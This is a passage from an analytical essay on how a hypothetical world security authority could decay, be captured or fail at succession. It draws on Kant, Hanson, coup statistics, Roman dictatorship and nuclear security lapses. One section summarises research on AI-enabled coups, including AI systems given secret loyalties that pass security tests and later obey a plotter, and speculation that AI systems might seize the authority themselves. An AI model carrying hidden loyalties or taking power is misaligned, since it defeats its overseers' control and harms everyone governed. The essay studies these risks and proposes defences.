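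Kant predicts in a single sentence that the despotism would collapse into anarchy, and he doesn't explain why or how long that would take. For an authority that suppresses weapons, the anarchy matters most because inspections would stop, whereas the despotism might keep them going. Kant grants that despotism brings a kind of peace, but a graveyard peace that comes from weakening everyone. He hopes instead for a peace that rests on a balance between lively competitors.

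Scholars disagree about which world states Kant had in mind. Pauline Kleingeld, in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004), argues that he was criticizing an empire in which one strong state absorbs the rest. Kant also wrote that reason requires states to form a world republic, and on her reading he objects only to forcing them to join, because that would override the laws their peoples have given themselves. Fang (2024), in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, replies that a state's violent origins don't make it despotic. Kant thought most states had begun in violence, and elsewhere he warned that states had become despotic by growing too large.

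Bostrom would accept a superpower that imposed its scheme on everyone else, and Kant's objection applies to that case on either reading of him. A federation that every state joined freely would avoid the objection only if Kleingeld is right.

Fang thinks technology can solve the problem of enforcing laws over great distances, but finds two longer-lasting worries in Kant's other writings. The first is that rulers without foreign enemies can do without their people's wealth and freedom. Rulers who fear war need wealth, which requires trade and some freedom, and that freedom lets people learn to criticize their government. The second is that people lose interest in public affairs that seem remote from their lives. Fang cites research showing that political participation falls as communities grow. How far this second worry applies depends on what the authority does. If it only inspected a few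 thousand laboratories, almost nobody might pay attention to it. Bostrom's compulsory surveillance collars would affect everyone every day, so people would be more likely to fear the authority than to ignore it.

### Which systems rot

In *Will World Government Rot?*, Robin Hanson argues that a world government could decay even if its rulers never became despots. He divides complex systems into those that renew themselves and those that *rot*, his word for growing more complex, rigid and ineffective with age. Biospheres accumulate innovations and spread into new niches, and industries with many diverse firms keep improving. Individual organisms, large software systems, legal codes, firms and empires tend to decay. Innovation also falls in industries dominated by a few firms or closely regulated worldwide. Hanson cites nuclear power, where he blames strong regulation for greatly increasing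 costs.

He explains the mechanism most fully for software. A program may start as a set of fairly separate modules. As customers want new features and the hardware changes, programmers make piecemeal alterations, many of which make one module depend on another. A change to one module then forces changes to others. Each improvement takes more work than the last, so people make fewer of them.

A simple model shows how connections between rules could make reform impossible. Suppose that each change to the authority's rules forces an average of *c* further changes, and that each of those forces *c* more. The expected total, including the first change, is then 1/(1 − *c*), which is 2 if *c* is 0.5, 10 if *c* is 0.9 and 100 if *c* is 0.99. At *c* = 1 it is infinite. Officials could therefore add connections for a long time with little effect and then find, fairly suddenly, that they could no longer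 reform anything. The authority would be at risk because scientific advances would keep adding to its list of forbidden technologies, and each new entry would need definitions, exemptions and inspection rules.

Hanson leaves open whether a world government would resemble the systems that rot or the ones that renew themselves, but his examples suggest it would rot unless it maintained some kind of population inside itself. A biosphere renews itself because some species die out and others replace them, and an industry does so because failing firms close. Both are populations. Most of the systems that rot are individuals, and a singleton is by definition an individual at the highest level.

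But some of the comparisons are weak. Animals age at least partly because natural selection does little to preserve a body after it has reproduced, and nothing similar applies to governments. Older firms grow more slowly, but Hanson notes that they are no more likely to die, and an authority does not need to grow. The evidence that empires become more fragile with age is mixed. Old firms and empires may also look feeble only because their competitors have improved.

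Software and law are closer comparisons, because the authority would also run on rules that people patch over time. But companies replace old software when something better is available, and a tangled legal system can keep working for centuries. English judges still use a common law that began to accumulate in the twelfth century. Hanson's analogies therefore give good reason to expect an authority that is slow and difficult to reform, but much less reason to expect a collapse. Slowness could still be fatal, because a ban on a new method of making pathogens would come too late if officials took fifteen years to pass it and students could learn the method in two.

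### What rivals do for a state

The legal scholar Ilya Somin develops Bostrom's three outside checks on bad government (emigration, competition and example) in *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* (2017) and in a later version for the Cato Institute, an American think tank. Somin favours free trade and a strong presumption of open borders, and he opposes a world state because nobody could emigrate from it.

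Somin argues that states compete for investment, trade and productive workers, which limits how badly they can tax and regulate. The example of the West helped end communism in eastern Europe, and the new democracies in Spain and Portugal probably helped inspire others in Latin America. He puts most weight on people's ability to move to another country, which he calls "foot voting". One ballot almost never decides an election, so most people have little reason to study the issues. A person who moves abroad gets the government she chose, so she has good reason to learn about it first. In a world democracy, voters would have to understand the problems of every continent, and none could move away if the others voted badly.

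Much of this concerns economic policy, which a narrow authority would leave alone. Countries under it could still compete for workers and investors, and Somin concedes that a world government might make migration easier by removing barriers. But the authority's own work would have no such checks. There would be no foreign service to compare its inspectors with, and a scientist who thought its bans foolish could not avoid them by moving abroad.

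### Failing without falling

The lack of rivals would also make a decaying world government more likely to survive, but less safe. A decaying state with strong neighbours often has to reform or lose a war, while a world government could go on failing for centuries.

Suppose the authority starts with a rate of one lapse per thousand years, each lapse has a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophe, and decay doubles the rate every century. Over 500 years it would have about 4.5 lapses and a 36 per cent chance of catastrophe. Without decay the chance would be about 5 per cent. If someone replaced the failing organization every 200 years and restored the original standard, the chance would be about 10 per cent, provided that the replacement did no harm. Rival states sometimes replace a neighbour's failing government, though usually by war.

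Hanson has warned that a bad world government could preserve itself easily because nothing outside would threaten it, but he has also predicted that the first attempt would end badly and put people off trying again. Large nations should be more efficient than small ones because they have larger markets. Since they are not more efficient overall, he infers that their governments must be considerably worse. He expects a world government to be an extreme case, promising more than it can deliver and leaving people visibly worse off. It would also lack the loyalty that outside enemies inspire, and would probably underestimate how angry people were. If a security authority collapsed early in this way, the dangerous knowledge would remain in circulation and a second authority would be harder to set up.

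Like Bostrom, Hanson calls world government a single point of failure. His extreme case is collective suicide, in which a world government chooses a course that ends civilization. He compares it to a person whose mood changes every month and who would die in any month when that mood was suicidal. That person would need a thousand safe months in a row to reach 83. If a world government had an individual's yearly suicide risk of 13.4 per 100,000, it would have a 26 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 years.

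The comparison with one person probably exaggerates the risk, because many officials would have to agree for years. States with nuclear arsenals can already destroy a great deal, and a world government would disarm them. A slow mistake seems more likely than deliberate self-destruction. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson lists among his old worries a decision to prevent the colonization of the universe, which people could make without wanting to die.

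Somin applies similar arithmetic to a democratic world government with a 1 per cent chance per year of becoming a dictatorship. The chance of it becoming one within a century is 63 per cent. Somin gives 37 per cent, which is the chance of avoiding dictatorship.

### How success weakens a guard

A body that succeeds in preventing rare disasters also removes the evidence that it is needed. If the authority deterred every would-be attacker for a century, that century would look the same as one in which nobody had wanted to attack. Foiled plots would help show that the authority was needed, but a very effective one would see few of them. Taxpayers would notice the cost, ambitious staff would go elsewhere, and leaders would be tempted to give an apparently idle organization other work.

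The American nuclear bomber force went through much of this after the Cold War. On 30 August 2007, a B-52 flew from Minot in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles that its crew believed were unarmed. Senator Carl Levin said that nobody noticed they were missing for over 36 hours, according to UPI's *Lack of focus on U.S. nukes 'extreme'* (2008). The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) traced the mistake to staff at Minot, who had swapped one rack of missiles for another on the movement plan but not in the crews' daily documents. The crew that opened the store did not notice the warheads, and three more groups then did not make their own checks. A crew at Barksdale followed the procedure and found them.

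The four checks at Minot were not independent, because the same habits had spread through all the crews. If they had been independent, and each had missed an armed missile one time in a hundred, all four would have failed together only one time in a hundred million. The first check should have taken about 45 minutes and finished before any other work began, but crews had started hitching up the trailer while it was under way. Some of the staff did not think that "verify" meant going to look. Crews had once marked unarmed missiles with placards and orange cones, but now used a single sheet of paper.

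The Defense Science Board's list of causes begins with a decline in attention to nuclear weapons since the end of the Cold War. Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for nuclear forces, had taken on seven other missions, including space and network warfare. B-52 aircrews and weapons handlers typically estimated that they spent 5 to 20 per cent of their time on nuclear work. In 1990 generals, admirals and senior civilians had worked mainly on nuclear weapons, but by 2007 colonels, navy captains and mid-level officials were doing that work. The board thought there were good reasons for most of these changes but worried about their combined effect. Official panels had been warning of the decline since 1995. General Larry Welch, who led the inquiry, told the Senate that inspections had also become too narrow to really show whether units were ready, according to *Nuclear Inspections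 Lacking* in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

Part of this account should be discounted somewhat, because people who investigate a neglected mission often believe in it and may overstate how much status and money it deserves. The Federation of American Scientists complained in *The Minot Investigations* that a second official task force had slid from investigating the incident into promoting nuclear weapons. That bias would not change the fact that checks were skipped.

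The decline was also uneven. Land-based missile crews and submarine crews had lost the same Soviet enemy, yet the Defense Science Board found little change in their focus. The missile wings had no other mission, and their staff still signed for each warhead when it changed hands. This suggests that losing a rival does not have to ruin a guard force, and that having a single job helps. That is a practical argument for keeping the authority's mandate narrow.

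### Two more lapses

The Y-12 complex in Tennessee stores highly enriched uranium and planned to spend about $150 million on security in 2012. On 28 July that year, three protesters cut through three fences, defaced the storage building and beat on its wall with a hammer. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General found in its *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) that one critical camera had been out of service for about six months. A working camera showed the intruders, but the officer operating it did not notice them. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside, and guards who heard the hammering assumed it was maintenance. The first officer to reach the scene noticed the protesters only when they walked up to his car to surrender.

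A senior official told the inquiry that false alarms and heavy use of stopgap measures may have made the guards complacent. The site had also cut its patrols in response to planned budget reductions, which headquarters justified partly by citing new technology. Reports to Washington remained favourable because they relied on the contractors' self-assessments.

In the case of smallpox, nobody knew there was anything to guard. An international agreement allows only two laboratories, one in Atlanta and one in Russia, to hold the virus (The Washington Times, 2014). In July 2014 a researcher at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), clearing out a cold room near Washington before a move, found boxes containing 327 abandoned vials. Six held smallpox virus, according to Bernard's *Report of the Blue Ribbon Panel to Review the 2014 Smallpox Virus*. The FDA thought someone had probably left the boxes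 there between 1946 and 1964, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Smallpox find was among hundreds of other long-lost vials, FDA says* (2014). The official panel never learned who had left them. It found that neither the FDA nor the National Institutes of Health, which owned the campus, had made any one person fully responsible for the room and its contents, according to The Scientist's *Smallpox Kerfuffle Reveals Biosecurity Problems*.

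These cases can't show how often lapses happen, because they are famous examples and nobody can count the ones that stay hidden. They do show that a rich government can fail at this work even when it takes the danger seriously. None of the three killed anyone, but luck had a lot to do with that. The intruders at Y-12 were protesters who gave themselves up, and the person who found the smallpox reported it.

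### Attempts to prevent decay

A harmless scare can restore vigilance. The Minot incident led to firings, new training and the creation of a command devoted to nuclear weapons, and ten years later Air & Space Forces Magazine credited it with wide-ranging improvements. But a review about three and a half years after the incident still found serious problems, according to Kristensen in *Defense Science Board*. The authority could not count on its first scare being harmless, since a single escaped pathogen might kill billions. It could stage mock attacks instead, but guards can cheat. After the Y-12 intrusion, an inspector found a copy of the next day's security test in a guard official's patrol car, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General reported.

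Competition inside the authority might replace some of the pressure that rivals provide. Hanson notes in *Dangers of Competent Governance* that organizations often use internal competition at smaller scales. The authority could run two inspection services, for example, and reward each for finding what the other had missed. Kant thought a good constitution could govern even a "race of devils" if they were intelligent and it set their selfish aims against one another. But the authority could call off the contest between its services whenever the results became embarrassing. Somin thinks a federal structure might also restrain a world government, but central power has tended to grow in the United States, Canada and Australia, especially during crises. Regions could not compete by trying weaker controls, because a plague released in one would spread to the rest.

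Another option is to rebuild the authority periodically. Hanson's example is the emperor Justinian, who had Roman law restructured and simplified. Programmers similarly reorganize old code, but Hanson thinks this helps only for a time and that people eventually discard almost every large system. The authority would have to avoid a gap between the old organization and the new one, perhaps by running both for a decade at roughly twice the cost. Choosing who carries out the reform is harder. Justinian could overrule anyone who profited from the old confusion, and a person with that much power over the authority could also rewrite its mandate.

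Hanson asks whether keeping a world government simple and modular, with few dependencies between its parts, would be enough. One of his readers proposes that such a government handle only planet-wide threats and basic rights, so that everything else can fail and recover locally. In the model above, this would keep *c* low. The drawback is that problems can go unaddressed when responsibility is split between modules. The smallpox vials sat in a building that one agency leased from another, and at Y-12 one contractor managed the cameras while another managed the guards.

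Machines would not get bored. They could check every warhead every hour for centuries, and one watching the camera feed at Y-12 might well have spotted the intruders. But the sensors there failed because people had put off repairing them, and one camera broke again within days of being repaired. A fully automated authority would need machines that repaired other machines, and people could still cut its budget. It would also run on large software systems, which are Hanson's clearest example of rot. These could become too tangled to change while still carrying out their old instructions perfectly.

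A world government that avoided decay would pose a different danger. Hanson invented *futarchy*, a form of government in which people vote on goals and betting markets decide which policies would best achieve them. He hopes it would be far more competent than existing governments, and he had thought a world futarchy might prevent the collapse of civilization. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he admits that he had overlooked what it might do with bad goals. If people told it to preserve itself for as long as possible and keep residents happy in the meantime, it might prevent any rival from arising while people lived comfortably and humanity shrank towards extinction.

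*Dangers of Competent Governance* gives a reason this could happen without anyone wanting it. Hanson thinks weak government in the past left room for competition between societies, which weeded out harmful customs. Strong government would let a society function with less competition, so its culture could drift further into dysfunction. If several such governments exist, he expects the better-directed societies to prevail in the long run, after a possibly painful transition. Under a single world government, there would be no other society to prevail.

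## Capture of the authority's powers

*Capture* happens when a person or group takes over the authority's powers for ends outside its mandate. An authority that stayed alert and competent for centuries would still be at risk, because a body that works well is worth taking over. Inspections might well continue after capture, since a dictator who controlled the authority would have his own reasons to keep plagues and cheap bombs away from his subjects. He might even fund the inspectors better than his predecessors did. Capture is therefore a failure of fidelity, and usually of safety, but it need not shorten the authority's life.

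### Why anyone would want it

Anyone who seized the authority would control the world's only army, so there would be no foreign armies to remove them, as there were for the Nazis and Cambodia's Khmer Rouge. They would also control a surveillance system built to find bomb-makers, which they could use just as easily to find opponents. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who fears that alarm about catastrophes will push governments into policies, such as widespread surveillance, that totalitarians could easily take over. The organisation agrees that the risk is serious, but also thinks the world may need strong international institutions, and says it doesn't know how to weigh the two.

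It puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 per cent, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. That estimate offers little reassurance about a world authority. It is low partly because a totalitarian regime would first have to dominate much of the world, and the authority's founders would already have established that dominance.

The more a plotter stands to gain, the lower the chance of success he can accept. Suppose he gains *V* if he succeeds, loses *C* if he fails, and succeeds with probability *p*. The attempt is worthwhile on average if *pV* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means that *p* must exceed *C*/(*V* + *C*). He needs a better than even chance if *V* equals *C*, but only a better than one in ten chance if *V* is nine times *C*. Few plotters calculate like this, but world power would probably tempt people whose chances were too poor for them to try to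 take over a national government.

The authority could watch its own officials more closely than any state ever has, which would make plotting harder, and it would have no foreign enemies to sponsor a plot. But whoever ran this surveillance would be better placed than anyone else to seize control.

### Three routes

*Seizure by insiders* is the fastest route to capture. For example, the head of the surveillance service could arrest the governing council one night and start giving the orders himself. Because he would have openly broken the law, the staff would at least know that they had to choose whether to obey him.

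In a *takeover by a faction*, that moment may never come. A council might have fifteen members who each serve fifteen years, with one seat falling vacant every year and the other members choosing the replacement. A political movement that won nine seats could then fill every later vacancy and hold the whole council within fifteen years, without breaking a rule. The faction could also be a region, a church or the company that supplies the surveillance software. Groups with strong opinions win appointments in any government, so outsiders would find it hard to tell when ordinary politics had become capture. 80,000 Hours describes one version, in which efforts to stop people misusing technology slowly give power to totalitarians, who use the same tools to keep that power.

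In *extension of emergency powers*, the rightful leaders keep powers that were meant to be temporary. After a plague escapes, the council might give its director a one-year power to hold suspects without trial, then renew it every year because the plague could return. An authority created for security would be especially prone to this, since it routinely deals with emergencies. The best-known historical example is from Rome.

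### The Roman dictatorship

The Roman Republic normally elected two consuls to its highest office for a year, and each could block the other. In an emergency, one of them could name a *dictator* to deal with a specific problem, usually after the Senate had recommended someone. According to traditional accounts, a dictator could serve for six months at most, though recorded practice does not always fit that limit. Most dictators gave up their powers as soon as they could. Many had routine tasks, such as holding elections while the consuls were away at war.

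A Roman dictator had almost absolute power within his assigned task but little outside it. He needed the Senate's approval to draw money from the treasury, and a dictator appointed to hold an election could not take command of an army against the Senate's wishes. The other magistrates stayed in office under him. The tribunes, who represented the common people, seem to have kept their veto.

The historian Mark Wilson argues in *Dictator* that the Roman dictatorship depended more on custom than on law. The Senate and people trusted the consul to choose a suitable man, and everyone trusted that man to solve the problem and step down. Conditions in the early Republic also helped. Wars were short and close to home, the soldiers were citizens who expected to return to their farms, and a dictator would soon have to live among the people he had commanded.

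After the war against Hannibal, the Romans left the dictatorship unused for 120 years. Their wars had become long and distant, so they relied on generals whose commands they could extend. When Lucius Cornelius Sulla revived the office in 82 BC, nobody alive had seen a dictator resign. He had just won a civil war, and his army controlled the city. A new law made him dictator, gave him power to remake the constitution and approved what he had already done, including his published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill. The law set no date for him to leave, but he eventually stepped down, and Wilson considers him fairly faithful to the old pattern.

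Julius Caesar went further. In 49 BC he was dictator for eleven days and held elections. He then held the office for about a year, was appointed for ten years in 46, and early in 44 became dictator for life. Each appointment had a legal form and made the next seem less strange. Senators murdered him within weeks, and Mark Antony passed a law abolishing the dictatorship. Nobody revived it, but Caesar's heir, Augustus, gathered similar powers under other titles, and the republic was not restored.

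The limits failed because, by the first century BC, nobody could enforce them against a general whose soldiers looked to him for rewards and land. When Sulla first marched on Rome, in 88 BC, his soldiers followed him even though all but one of his senior officers refused to, according to the historian Appian. Custom might have restrained such a general, but the Romans had let it lapse.

The authority could copy most of the Roman rules, but not the most important one, which was to resign when the job was done. Its leaders could always truthfully say that the danger remained. Expiry dates could limit particular emergency powers, but not the basic powers of inspection and force.

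### How often insiders succeed

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, counted 457 coup attempts in 94 countries, of which 227, or 49.7 per cent, succeeded. They define a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other members of the state elite to remove the sitting chief executive, and count it as a success if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. They compiled the list by merging fourteen earlier datasets, discarding events that didn't fit their definition and adding a few new ones.

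The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts between 1945 and early 2026, a success rate of 54 per cent. It also lists 281 conspiracies. Powell and Thyne leave out plots because they are hard to verify and because governments sometimes invent them to justify repression. If all 281 were real, the success rate falls to 41 per cent, and undiscovered plots would lower it further. A person who starts plotting therefore probably has a less than even chance of success, which rises to about even if the plot gets as far as moving troops.

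The yearly rate matters more for the authority. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a study of how leaders lose office, records 245 successful coups between 1950 and 2024. That period covers more than 12,000 country-years, so the average country had about a 2 per cent chance of a successful coup each year. At that rate, insiders would capture the authority about once every fifty years.

But the average mixes very different countries. Powell and Thyne count only twelve coup attempts in Europe over 61 years, four of them successful. Europe had very roughly 2,000 country-years in that period, so the rate of successful coups was about 0.2 per cent a year. If the authority were as hard to seize as a European state, insiders would capture it about once every 500 years.

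Failed coups would be dangerous too, because suppression would lapse during each one. Powell and Thyne count the 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev as a failure, although the plotters held power for three days.

These figures also cover only one of the three routes. Powell and Thyne exclude legal changes of power, and they dropped 52 events in which a chief executive seized extra powers for himself. Their definition excludes Caesar's appointment for life and would also exclude a movement's slow takeover of the council. The total rate of capture must therefore be higher than the coup rate, though nobody knows by how much.

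Coup attempts became less common after the mid-1960s, but 12 of the 18 between 2003 and 2010 succeeded. The counts may change. On their current data page, Powell and Thyne list an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and warn that substantial revisions will follow.

### Who tries to take power

World power might also attract unusually dangerous people. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) discuss people who score very high on some of the *Dark Tetrad* traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others with no regard for morality), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. They argue that such people often rise to power and "might even be overrepresented" among business, military and political leaders. Narcissists and Machiavellians tend to be obsessed with power and fame, and may also be better than others at getting them, especially in unstable countries where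 people who hesitate to betray or murder their rivals are at a disadvantage.

The evidence for this is only suggestive. The main examples are dictators such as Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Psychologists can judge their personalities only from a distance, and historians may notice cruelty more readily in leaders who did great harm. Power may also make people worse once they have it. Althaus and Baumann raise these doubts and accept that extremist ideologies have plausibly mattered much more than personality, but reply that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and did far less harm. That is a reasonable argument that a leader's character matters in an autocracy, but it doesn't show how common malevolent leaders are.

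Even a small bias towards malevolent leaders would matter over a long period. Suppose that 1 per cent of people are malevolent and that they are five times as likely as anyone else to become head of the authority. About 5 per cent of its heads would then be malevolent. If each head served twenty years, the chance of at least one malevolent head in five hundred years would be 71 per cent, compared with 22 per cent if malevolent people had no advantage.

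The founders could screen candidates. In this example, a test that caught four out of five dangerous candidates would cancel their advantage but leave the 22 per cent. Current tests would probably do worse, because they rely mostly on interviews and questionnaires, in which a clever candidate can lie. Althaus and Baumann want researchers to develop measures that people cannot fake, perhaps using the judgement of former colleagues. Much of the existing research was done on prisoners, so it covers only people who were caught.

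People also misjudge powerful men they have met. Truman, for example, believed that Stalin would keep his agreements. *What is malevolence*, a later essay on these traits, adds that people who have them can also hold moral convictions. A candidate with these traits could therefore sincerely believe in protecting humanity, and his sincerity might help him get the job.

### Staff who refuse orders

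*Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025), an interview with the researcher, begins with how people stage coups without AI. They usually need helpers, who can refuse. Powell and Thyne report that Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, attempted a coup in 1962 and failed because he could not win support throughout the army. Helpers can also reveal the plot. If 500 people have to know about it, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is 0.7 per cent, compared with 95 per cent if only five have to know.

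Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove the need for helpers, so that a very small group or even one person could take over an established democracy. They describe three ways this could happen:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- Developers could give AI systems a secret loyalty, so that military robots pass their security tests and later carry out a coup.
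- A few people with exclusive access to the most capable systems could use them to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons until they were strong enough to seize power.

This argument concerns future technology, and no such coup has tested it. But the authority would be unusually exposed because its founders would deliberately give it exclusive access to the strongest tools. The failures of human guards at Minot and Y-12 also make machines look attractive as replacements. If the authority replaced its inspectors with machines that stay alert, it would lose people who might refuse to arrest the council.

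Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI developers to set and enforce rules against using their systems for coups, audit the systems for secret loyalties, and share access with several parties. They want governments to adopt principles for their own use of AI, oversee developers more closely, and buy critical systems from several independent suppliers.

Under the first of these proposals, a guard machine would refuse unlawful orders. It could be more reliable than a human guard, since nobody could bribe it with land or threaten its family. However, thousands of identical machines would in effect act as one, so they would all refuse an unlawful order or, if someone had planted a secret loyalty in them, all obey it. Buying from several suppliers reduces this danger. If a plot needed the cooperation of three independent systems, and each had a 5 per cent chance of being corrupt, there would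 be a 1 in 8,000 chance that all three were. But it would be hard to keep the systems independent for centuries when all three suppliers had the same customer.

Having machines refuse unlawful orders also works much better against a sudden seizure than against the other two routes. Sulla got a law passed that approved his killings afterward, and Caesar received his powers by legal grants. Machines that followed the law would have obeyed both men once those measures had passed. The founders could build machines that also refused certain lawful orders, but they would then have to decide in advance which changes nobody could ever make.

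Sharing access is the hardest proposal to apply to the authority. In a world of many states, rival governments and companies can hold comparable systems and check one another. A singleton can share its systems only with bodies inside itself, and it would no longer be a singleton if any of those bodies became strong enough to defeat the centre. The authority would have to divide control of its systems so that no one office could use them alone, while keeping the authority as a whole able to act within hours.

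In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argues that a human coup of this kind would also make it easier for AI to take power. The plotter would have to rely on AI systems to seize control and could not easily use people to keep those systems in check at the same time. If the systems' goals differed from his, they might then take the authority from him, leaving it under the control of AI that nobody had chosen. This is speculation, but the logic is sound, and it gives even a selfish plotter a reason to hesitate.

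### Getting the authority back

The harm from capture depends partly on how long it lasts. Suppose the authority is always either sound or captured. A sound authority is captured at a rate of *a* per year, and a captured one recovers at a rate of *b* per year. If *p* is the probability that it is captured, then *p* grows by *a*(1 − *p*) per year through new captures and shrinks by *bp* through recoveries. These balance when

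*p* = *a*/(*a* + *b*)

which is the share of time that the authority spends captured in the long run.

Let *a*, the yearly chance of capture, be 0.001, so that a sound authority lasts a thousand years on average before someone captures it. If recovery then takes a hundred years on average, *b*, the yearly chance of recovery, is 0.01 and the authority spends 9 per cent of the time captured. If recovery takes ten thousand years, *b* is 0.0001 and the authority spends 91 per cent of the time captured.

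| Capture rate per year | Recovery rate 0.01 | Recovery rate 0.001 | Recovery rate 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.001 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 9% | 50% |

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured either rate for a world authority. The long-run share depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so making recovery ten times easier reduces that share as much as making capture ten times rarer.

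The authority's early centuries would provide little evidence of which case it was in. If *a* is 0.001, the chance that a new authority is under a captor's control after one century is 6 per cent when *b* is 0.01 and 9 per cent when *b* is 0.0001. After a thousand years, the chances are 9 per cent and 61 per cent respectively.

History gives some hope that a captured authority could recover. The online essay *Singleton* points out that several despotic regimes improved from the inside, including the Soviet Union after Stalin and China after Mao. It tentatively concludes that dictatorships are not very stable, so the world would not necessarily stay in one. But the essay describes this as an impression from a few examples, and admits that a singleton would lack the outside pressures that may have helped those regimes improve. It suggests studying isolated societies instead, such as Japan under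 the Tokugawa shoguns. That regime lasted more than 250 years and fell fifteen years after American warships arrived to demand that Japan open its ports, a kind of foreign pressure that a captured world authority would not face.

New technology could make recovery even rarer. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill suggests that a dictator who could design the next generation to approve of him would not even need surveillance. If a captor reached lock-in escape velocity, *b* would keep falling, and the long-run share of time in captivity could approach 100 per cent even if capture were rare.

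Many defences against capture would also protect a captor. Constant surveillance of officials stops both plotters and reformers from organizing, and machines that nobody can reprogram will keep obeying whoever first gained control of them. Suppose the founders adopt a defence that makes capture ten times rarer but recovery a hundred times rarer. If *a* started at 0.001 and *b* at 0.01, the long-run share of time the authority spends captured would rise from 9 to 50 per cent.

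## Succession and the end of mortal rulers

A captured authority might recover simply because its captor died. But death also removes good leaders, so the authority would need a new head every few decades, however well the old one had served. A successor may have different aims, which puts fidelity at risk. The contest for the post may also split the organization, and suppression could lapse while the factions fought.

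In Europe between 1000 and 1800, a monarch's death brought insecurity that lasted until a successor was established on the throne. Successions set off civil wars and wars between states, according to OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022). A world authority would have no neighbouring states to fight, but its successions could still set off civil wars.

### Caplan's dilemma

In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) considers whether a totalitarian world order could last. In the excerpts he posted on Econlib (2005), he says the best thing about the main totalitarian regimes is that they were short-lived. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted less than thirteen years before foreign armies destroyed it. The Soviet and Chinese regimes softened from within after a leader died. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and the Communist Party lost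 power in 1991. After Mao died, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives and began to move towards a market economy.

Caplan asks whether these short lives were inherent in totalitarianism or just luck. If they were luck, later totalitarians could learn from the failures and last much longer. He thinks succession is the key, because a regime endures only if its next leaders still believe in it. He describes a "totalitarian dilemma" in which future leaders who can see how people live in freer countries may stop believing, but a regime that shielded them from outside influences would fall dangerously behind its rivals.

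The career of Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, fits the argument well. He was born after the revolution of 1917, and when he came to power he found that his country had lost a sixty-year competition with the West, according to The New York Review of Books. Without drastic economic reform, the system he inherited would have declined.

A world government would not face the second half of the dilemma, because it could isolate its future leaders without falling behind a rival, and they would have no freer country to envy. Caplan concludes that the main political danger is movement towards world government, and the main technological danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession.

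However, some of the softening may have had domestic causes that would also exist under a world government. A reader's comment in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism* suggests that a dictator, both on the way to power and afterwards, gets rid of everyone almost as ruthless as he is, so the people left to succeed him are milder. The same reader thinks North Korea may be an exception because its founder could pass power to his own family, though another reader doubts that family succession is a good way to produce equally brutal heirs. Stalin's surviving colleagues also had an obvious personal interest in ending the purges. A world government would remove much of Gorbachev's reason to reform, but it might not remove Khrushchev's.

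Luck may also have played a larger part than Caplan's examples suggest. In *A Hard Act to Follow*, Torigian (2023) discusses his research disputing the conventional account of how Khrushchev and Deng won the power struggles after Stalin and Mao. His book on the subject is called *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*, and if those things decided the struggles, a harder man with more prestige could have won either. A later leader can also tighten a regime again. In an interview with the Kellogg Institute, the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that China, which came close to real political reform in the 1980s, is now nearer to totalitarianism than to ordinary authoritarian rule.

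### When an autocrat dies in office

Caplan uses only a few famous cases. *When Dictators Die*, by Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, examines all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012, and finds that little usually happened afterward. Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* gives their figures comparing these deaths with other ways autocrats left power, such as coups, revolts and term limits.

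| | After a death in office | After other exits |
|---|---|---|
| Regime still in place the next year | 87% | 43% |
| Regime still in place after five years | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year of the exit | 6% | 32% |

Their explanation is that the people around a dead dictator had chosen to support him and keep their privileges by quickly agreeing on a replacement. When Uzbekistan's president, Islam Karimov, died in 2016, power should have passed to the chairman of the Senate. It went to the prime minister instead, and the political system carried on.

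The comparison makes natural death look somewhat less disruptive than it is. The "other exits" include coups, so we should expect coups to be common among them. The leaders who died in office had also ruled for an average of 16 years, against seven for the rest, so most were men whom nobody had managed to remove.

Institutions made a difference. Highly personal dictatorships, which lack a strong party or military, collapsed after 22 per cent of these deaths, and institutionalized ones after 6 per cent. The lower rate is good for a dictatorship but far too high for an authority that has to last. With a 6 per cent chance of collapse every 16 years, such an authority would have about a 2 per cent chance of surviving a thousand years.

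These findings do not contradict Caplan, because Kendall-Taylor and Frantz count a regime as intact if the same group holds power under the same rules. The Communist Party still governed the Soviet Union five years after Stalin died, and China five years after Mao died, but both countries had changed course. A handover can therefore change what the authority does even if the authority survives. That change would be welcome if the previous head had captured the authority, but if the previous head had been faithful to the mandate, the mandate could be lost without a collapse to alert anyone.

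### Rules for choosing an heir

An autocrat takes a risk whether or not he names a successor. Without one, his supporters cannot coordinate on a replacement, so they start preparing for a fight before he dies. But a named successor becomes a rival who gains power when the autocrat dies and may not want to wait. Political scientists call this second risk the *crown-prince problem*.

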